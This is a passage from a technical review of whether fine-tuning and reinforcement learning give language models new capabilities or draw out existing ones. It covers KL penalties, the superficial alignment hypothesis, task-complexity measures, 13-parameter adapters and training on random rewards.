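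Many recent training runs use a very weak penalty or none. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented this. At that β, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by exp(10,000), or about 10⁴³⁴³, which is enough to make practically any answer dominant. Such a weak penalty may therefore stabilize training while barely restricting the optimum.

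*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, leaves the penalty out because these models move far from their starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because two copies of the model didn't fit into the memory of two graphics processors. Without a penalty, p0 disappears from the objective, so any distribution over the highest-scoring answers is optimal.

Other limits can take the penalty's place. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance also keeps it close to the starting model, although Korbak's theorem doesn't strictly cover that case. More importantly for new capabilities, the first attempts still come from the starting model. Removing the penalty lets the model move further, but training still needs a successful attempt to reinforce. If the starting model solves a problem once in a trillion tries,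 a run without a penalty gets the same zero rewards as a run with a strong one.

### Changing what gets sampled

Developers often run reinforcement learning for a long time and let the reference model change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, because the penalty for diverging from the reference otherwise grows until the model almost stops improving. Korbak's thesis describes successive training stages in Bayesian terms, with the posterior from one stage becoming the prior for the next.

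In theory, repeated rounds of fine-tuning still produce a reweighting of p0. If each round reaches its optimum and uses the same reward, n rounds multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(nR/β), just as one round with a penalty n times weaker would. Nine rounds at β = 1 raise the success rate on the one-in-1,000 problem to 89 per cent.

But after every update the model samples from a different distribution, which can greatly change what it finds. Suppose the trillion-to-one problem requires four independent steps, the base model gets each one right once in 1,000 tries, and the training set includes easier problems that each need only one of the steps. In a few thousand attempts, the model will usually get every step right at least once, and reinforcement learning can then raise its success rate on each to 90 per cent. If it uses the steps equally well on the hard problem, it will solve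 it 66 per cent of the time. Its answers to the hard problem have moved 34 bits from the base model's, almost as far as in the one-stage case, but the search took thousands of attempts instead of a trillion.

Supporters of the selection view can reply that the base model could already produce every step. But producing the complete solution would have taken far more attempts than is realistic, so by Li and Liu's definition the training has created a capability. The example works only if there are suitable easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps, and if the model applies what it learned from them elsewhere.

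The formula leaves out this last condition because it treats each prompt separately. If the model were trained only on the hard problem, it would never earn a reward and its answers would never change. But in a network, all prompts share the same weights, so an update that makes a step more likely in one problem can also make it more likely in a problem the model has never solved.

Because tasks share weights, training on one can also make a model worse at others. *APO* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty on models that process images and text. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster at first but later declined, and it consistently did worse on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes this to forgetting. Shared weights therefore leave room for new capabilities, but what a model learns on one problem won't necessarily help it with another.

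### Demonstrations from outside the model

Supervised fine-tuning fits the formula as well, at least on paper. Li and Liu ask what reward would make q* equal to the distribution of the demonstrations, p_demo, and the answer is

R(x,y) = β ln [ p_demo(y|x) / p0(y|x) ]

The same method works for any target, provided that the base model gives every response in it some probability, as a softmax always does. Therefore, being able to write a training run as a reweighting is not evidence that the base model already had the capability. According to Li and Liu, the reweighting account reaches its limit when p0 approaches zero for a demonstrated response and the required reward grows without bound.

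Fine-tuning most clearly could create new capabilities when it uses demonstrations, because the model doesn't have to find solutions itself. If a stronger model or a person writes out a solution that the weaker model would produce once in a trillion attempts, the weaker model can learn from it immediately. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, can take this further. In the version that *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) analyses, the student writes the text, and its reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of its own. Training then pulls the student towards the teacher, and the student's original distribution is only the starting point.

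In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, initially scored zero on a test of extended interaction, even with eight attempts per problem. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations raised its single-attempt success rate to 10 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 17 and 25 per cent, depending on the method. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone would have had few if any successes to reward, so the demonstrations probably made the later gains possible. But we can't tell from eight failures per problem whether the demonstrations taught the small model how to do the task or only what kind of reply the task required.

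## The superficial alignment hypothesis and training on few examples

Demonstrations can teach a model a skill or only show it what kind of reply to give, and the number it needs helps distinguish the two. The best-known argument for the selection view is based on an assistant that researchers at Meta and three universities made in 2023 by fine-tuning a language model on only 1,000 examples.

### What the hypothesis claims

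*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, alignment picks one of the many ways a base model could continue a question. The paper adds the corollary that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

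One of these claims can be true while another is false. Knowledge could come from pretraining even if alignment taught more than format, such as how to combine known facts better. A format could also take a hundred thousand examples to learn. And a small training set might work because it contains a compact method that the model never had. So the success of small datasets supports the hypothesis without proving it, and gains from larger ones don't refute it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes such disputes to vague terms and redefines the hypothesis in terms of program length.

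### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

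Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat, although more varied prompts and better-filtered answers did raise them. But LIMA became much better at conversation when the team added 30 multi-turn conversations to its training data, which had contained none. In ten test conversations, its failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty conversations can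 hardly teach a model how people refer back to earlier remarks, so LIMA had probably learned this in pretraining.

### Comparing base and aligned models token by token

If alignment mostly selects a format, a base model and its aligned version should agree on most words. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7b, the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

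The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and refusal words, and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites this concentration of differences in early and stylistic tokens as support for the hypothesis.

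These percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers would be. At this rate, a 200-token answer contains about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a single one can change the rest of the answer. The base model also benefited from an opening that the chat model wrote.

A prompt, instead of fine-tuning, can get a base model to start answering as an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains a description of the assistant and three sample answers. At 671 words, it is about a seventh as long as Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its chat version averaged 4.67. The weaker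 Llama-2-7b rose from 2.90 with a bare template to 4.33 with URIAL, still below its chat version's 4.47.

This is better evidence for selection than LIMA is. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the base model could already do whatever it did well when prompted. But the evidence covers only the kinds of task tested. The open models were weak at mathematics and coding with or without fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues accept that those skills may still need fine-tuning.

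### A thousand worked solutions

Two teams extended the argument to mathematics in early 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, mostly from competitions and exams, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its working for each. They discarded questions that two existing Qwen models could already solve, chose 1,000 of the rest for variety and length of working, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

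The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. The model solved 17 when the program also kept it from finishing early by adding the word "Wait" to its working. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the training solutions correct, so the model may have gained more from the style of reasoning in them than from their content. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was present from pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as showing that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights.

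In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 problems filtered from tens of millions. The solutions came from human experts and several models, and the team favoured those that explained each step and checked the results often. They also tried two much larger datasets and repeated the 817-problem training on an older Qwen model of the same size and architecture. MATH500, the second test in the table, is a set of 500 competition problems.

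| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO, 817 examples | 10.0% | 60.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative. After fine-tuning on the same 817 solutions, one model was strong at mathematics and the other was poor, so the solutions can't have contained most of the skill. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretraining data, which were better for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen1.5, particularly in mathematics and code.

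But neither team started from a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-32B-Chat had both already been post-trained, and some of the difference between them could come from that training. The experiments show that a thousand examples were enough when added to earlier post-training, but not that they would have been enough without it.

The evidence that more examples wouldn't help is also weak. A model trained on all 59,000 of Muennighoff and colleagues' questions solved 16 AIME problems, one more than the model trained on a thousand, and their confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 better. DeepSeek's R1-distill, a model of the same size fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from a different teacher, scored 72.6 per cent. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could achieve that.

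Both teams also taught their models to write long solutions that check and correct themselves. A supporter of the hypothesis can call this a format, since the model could already carry out the individual steps. But the effect was not superficial, because the model went from solving a sixth of the AIME problems to more than half. In Li and Liu's terms, some of these problems may have been behind barriers, and the habit of checking lets the model recover from an early mistake.

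### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to about 74 per cent. Training on a different single problem raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9.

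The model had little to learn from the sail problem. Before training, it usually carried out every step correctly up to the last, taking the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, and 57.8 per cent of the base model's attempts gave this answer. Only 6.3 per cent gave 12.8, the answer in the answer key. The model learned to give 12.8 within 100 training steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that.

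"One example" here means one problem, which the model attempted 1,024 times in every training step, or more than 1.4 million times by step 1,400. Each attempt received a score. The developer supplied almost no mathematics, so the improvement on other problems must have come from what the model could already do. Wang and colleagues tried training on several other problems, one at a time, and all but two raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The model seldom earned a reward on those two.

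Much of the improvement, however, may not have been in reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that a large part of it came from correcting the format of the answers, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set. They also trained the model with no reward for correct answers, using only a term that makes its choice of tokens more varied, and its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. The base model's starting score of 36 per cent must therefore have been well below its ability, and the jump to 74 exaggerates how much better it became at mathematics.

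*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. The model could not have learned biology from a mathematics problem, so here too the training probably made existing knowledge easier to use.

### When raters reward style

LIMA's evidence came mostly from the preferences of people and chatbots, and a confident manner can mislead both. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, largely ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of users. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base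 models, and sometimes worse. In one example, an imitation model explained a reinforcement learning technique with the same structure as ChatGPT, giving an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was wrong throughout while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

This weakens the evidence for the hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself. If training on that much text from a stronger chatbot changes a model's manner but not its ability, fine-tuning was superficial in the sense Zhou and colleagues meant. Gudibande and colleagues also found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. But LIMA's 43 per cent result against GPT-4 is no longer evidence that its base model knew nearly as much as GPT-4.

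Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 factual questions greatly improved accuracy on a test of similar questions. Most of the test answers were probably not among those 6,000 answers, so the training may mainly have taught the model to recall facts in the form the test required.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured preference and accuracy on the same answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the other 46.5 per cent, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the other's 0.24 per cent. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate copy on questions that required combining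 two facts. Still, its preferences can't show that a thousand general examples are enough for mathematics, and the accuracy scores show that they weren't enough in this experiment.

### Retraining only the output layer

A model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix W converts h into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) kept the inner layers of base models fixed and trained only a correction ΔW, so that the scores (W + ΔW)h would match those of the aligned version as closely as possible. The correction can change which tokens the model prefers, but not how it computes h from the text. They call the knowledge captured by this correction superficial.

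For Llama 2, the correction removed toxic and harmful answers as completely as full alignment did, but it recovered only part of the improvement on GSM8K.

| Model | Base | With new output layer | Fully aligned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

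One problem asks for the total cost of some pastries. The unmodified base model added three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the new output layer, it set out the steps properly and got 204, 160 and 330, but gave their sum as 894. The aligned model wrote 694, which is correct. A count of changed tokens like Lin and colleagues' would give the digit that corrects the answer no more weight than a polite phrase such as "Thank you".

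Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, related to reasoning and the use of context. The gap suggests that post-training changed something useful in the inner layers, but the base model may already have had the skill, and post-training may only have made those layers apply it more dependably. The paper's results with prompts are mixed. URIAL raised Llama-2-13B from 6.6 to 17.7 per cent without changing any weights, which is over 40 per cent of what full alignment achieved, but it added barely one point on the 7B model.

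### When more examples keep helping

The corollary implies that improvement should stop early. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula therefore gives an accuracy of about 35 per cent after 100 examples, 48 per cent after 1,000 and 62 per cent after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would reach 100 per cent at around 280,000 examples, but accuracy was still rising at the largest training set used.

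Format errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes in mathematics correlates more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with format errors (r² = 0.93). This is weak evidence, because it rests on a handful of training set sizes and both kinds of error fall as the training set grows. The difference in how quickly the errors fell is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that a hundred examples teach everything that fine-tuning can teach.

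They infer that pretraining doesn't supply all of a model's capabilities, because with more fine-tuning examples models can "significantly improve their reasoning, or learn to apply it effectively". Improving reasoning fits the view that fine-tuning creates capabilities, while learning to apply it fits the view that fine-tuning selects existing ones. Scores that rise with more examples are consistent with either. If fine-tuning gradually raises a model's reliability on each step of a five-step problem from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 33 to 77 per cent, although it has learned no new step.

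Raghavendra and colleagues tested all their models without worked examples, so a low starting score could mean that the base model couldn't do the mathematics or that it didn't recognise what the test wanted. Telling these apart would require testing the base model with worked examples in its prompt, or with many attempts at each problem. According to the study's fitted curves, Llama-3-8B needs about 2,500 GSM8K examples to reach the accuracy that Llama-3-70B reaches with 100, so the amount of fine-tuning needed depends heavily on the base model. This fits the view that fine-tuning gives access to existing skills, but a stronger model might also learn new skills from fewer examples.

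The same team tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. After they trained the base model on a direct question about each event, it correctly answered 65 per cent of those questions and 37 per cent of follow-up questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the most-streamed artist of 2023. When they first fine-tuned the model on 2,700 older questions, many of them multi-step, and then on the news questions, the scores were 81 and 55 per cent. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, and a model can reason with some of them. Adding a hundred facts is still compatible with the hypothesis that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining.

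The scores from before the models were trained on any of these events are harder to explain. The base model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly, and the copy fine-tuned on older questions answered 32 per cent. The older questions contained no news from after the cutoff, so the copy was either guessing better or recalling facts that the base model had learned but seldom produced.

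## How much information fine-tuning has to add

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much information fine-tuning adds. A one-word label and a two-page proof each count as one example, and the model might have predicted most of the proof anyway. Some researchers count bits instead, which lets them compare prompts, training examples and changes to the weights on one scale. If a few hundred bits make a model good at a task that would take millions of bits to describe from scratch, most of the information needed for the task must already have been in the weights.

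### The shortest program for a task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

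C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program can't consult anything outside itself. To get 90 per cent of word problems right, it would have to cope with English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights, θ. The difference between the two is the information that the weights contain about the task:

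I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) is at most b bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short", so they plot the score against program length. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, which fits this version of the hypothesis because a higher score can require a longer program.

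No general method can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on the complexity. The paper builds such programs from prompts, training data and adapters. Each program's length includes the Python script and any data the script loads, but not standard software libraries.

To use a prompt, the program stores its text in compressed form, restores it and puts it before each question. The model itself does the compression, so a text takes about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, and text to which the model already assigns high probability takes few bits.

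The program can store training examples and fine-tune the model on them when it runs. It compresses each batch using the model as trained so far, so later batches take fewer bits if earlier ones made them easier to predict. The program can instead store an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. It stores these weights, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.

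Task complexity counts the size of the program that specifies a behaviour, but not the work of finding that program. An adapter adds only its own size to the count, even if it took 395,000 training examples to produce.

### A few kilobytes for school mathematics

Without adaptation, the three open models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K's word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. Much of that program is probably overhead, since the script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits. If this was a prompting program, as most of the shortest ones were, the prompt itself took about 650 bits, or about 80 characters of uncompressed text. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

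Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, stored training examples among the medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Retraining only the output layer, as Chen, Perin and colleagues did, produced long, inaccurate programs, so the part of the gain their method missed might still take few bits to specify.

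The smallest model, SmolLM3, seems to be an exception. Its base version reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4 per cent, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. But storing SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes almost exactly that much space, so the program is almost certainly a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning data compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the same training should, in principle, reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The 6.2 gigabytes are therefore a loose upper bound on the information needed to reach that score.

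Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. The pretrained version reached 67.6 per cent with a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference to the score of either Olmo3-7B or SmolLM3. They conclude that pretraining makes a good score possible, and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

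The comparison is weaker evidence of where the skill came from. A short program for the post-trained model could mean that post-training exposed an old skill or that it stored a new one in the weights. Both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and for the study's test of instruction following, so part of the adaptation had already happened. The pretrained checkpoints also came from the end of the first training stage, and SmolLM3 then went through 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training before post-training began.

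SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent between the two checkpoints, and none of the programs the study tried raised the earlier checkpoint's score that far. Either a short program exists that nobody found, or the later training added something. The study gives only an upper bound on the program length needed, so it can't rule out the first possibility. The tasks are also modest, and research mathematics may need more than the few kilobytes that were enough for school mathematics.

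### Whether a cheap skill was already there

When fine-tuning needs to add only a little information for a model to do a task, counting bits gives a reason to say the model already had the skill. A program that contains the model's weights and a short adaptation can do the task without outside help, so the task's complexity can be no greater than the compressed size of the weights plus the length of the adaptation. If the task requires millions of bits and the adaptation supplies a few thousand, the weights must supply the rest.

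This argument depends on the task needing millions of bits, but nobody can measure how many it needs. The task complexity paper does not estimate C(T_δ) because doing so would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a pretrained model.

A short program can also run for a long time. The rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a short program, and by running one, networks that started from random weights, with no skill at Go, learned to play. Parts of mathematics are similar, because a few axioms and a proof checker fit into a short program that could search for proofs for years. The hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it excludes such tasks because they have short programs even without the model, but it's hard to tell in advance which tasks those are.

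A short prompt that works immediately is therefore much better evidence of an existing skill than a short adapter that took a long training run to find. If the search for the adapter was long enough, Li and Liu would say that the training had created a capability, however few bits the adapter takes up.

### Learning curves for elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how much fine-tuning could add by training only a small, randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve, and the pattern held across several kinds of task and model families.

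At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, far too little to describe a complicated skill. But the first half of the gap may be easier to close than the rest. If a base model scores badly mainly because it rambles or puts its answers in the wrong place, a small change could correct that without changing its reasoning. The paper describes its curve only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

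A later paper led by Donoway, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposes a measure designed for this purpose. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model predicts examples it has never seen:

EDL = Σᵢ [ loss on example i before training on it − finished model's average loss on new examples ]

The result measures, in bits, how much generally useful information the model took from the data. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

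To see how this separates the two cases, suppose two models both start with a loss of 8 bits per answer and can both get down to 2. The first already has the skill, and its loss falls steadily over the first 10 examples. The second might be a small model learning hard chess puzzles that it has no idea how to solve, and its loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples. The definition then gives roughly these values:

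| Training examples | Skill elicited: total bits | Per example | Skill taught: total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.003 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.0003 | 30,000 | 0.3 |

The elicited model learns 30 bits almost immediately and then has nothing left to learn, so its average number of bits per example only falls as examples are added. The taught model learns almost nothing from 10 examples. Its average rises as long as each new example makes the earlier ones more useful, and falls only once the model has learned the skill. Both models had the same score before training, so a test at that point could not have distinguished them.

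*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds distinct patterns for elicitation and teaching. When a capability is elicited, a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance. Real training runs are less clear-cut than the table, though, because a model may learn the answer format from the first few examples and the skill from the next few thousand. For this reason, the paper on excess description length treats format learning as a separate early effect.

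### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest successful update so far comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 parameters, the model reached 95 per cent.

Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

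W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W and pick out the two directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers share. The update can strengthen, weaken or mix what W already does in those two directions, but it cannot store a new method of solving problems.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83 per cent with 13 of them and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and nothing tells the model which ones to ignore. A reward carries at most one bit, which records whether the attempt succeeded. The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so it supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward, of which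 the 13 numbers could store only 208.

Some of the improvement on GSM8K probably isn't better mathematics. In a second set of experiments, which used a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2 per cent before any training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers. Up to 12 of the 15 points gained in the first experiment may therefore reflect the prompt format. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2 per cent.

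Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already stores the knowledge and has to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. *Tina* (2025), which trained small reasoning models with larger adapters, similarly proposes that such adapters mainly learn the form of good reasoning. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as one would expect if those models had more to draw on. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which the team thinks may be because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The team tested only mathematics, mostly on models that had already been instruction-tuned.

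### Rewards that carry no information

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without supplying any information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse reward signals. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
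|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers can still give a model useful information, because many of them are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no such information, even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

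Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to over 95 per cent. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, or 70 per cent of the gain from random rewards, without changing any weights. Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could also raise the score considerably, so the model's score before training was a poor measure of what it could do.

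The same opening sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards can improve a model only by amplifying a useful habit that it learned in pretraining but underuses.

Researchers still dispute why random rewards amplify a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops any token's probability from changing by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise without ever reaching the limit. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and habits that were already common become more common. When they switched clipping off, random rewards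 no longer gave consistent improvements. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them. Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains, and leaves the question open.

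Results on the AIME contests are consistent with the suspicion that the model had memorised answers. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and every other reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

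Memorised answers and unused habits both come from pretraining, so either explanation supports the selection view of these gains. Neither accounts for all the effects of correct rewards. The model at first wrote more code with both correct and random rewards, but with correct rewards it then wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that it was learning something real.

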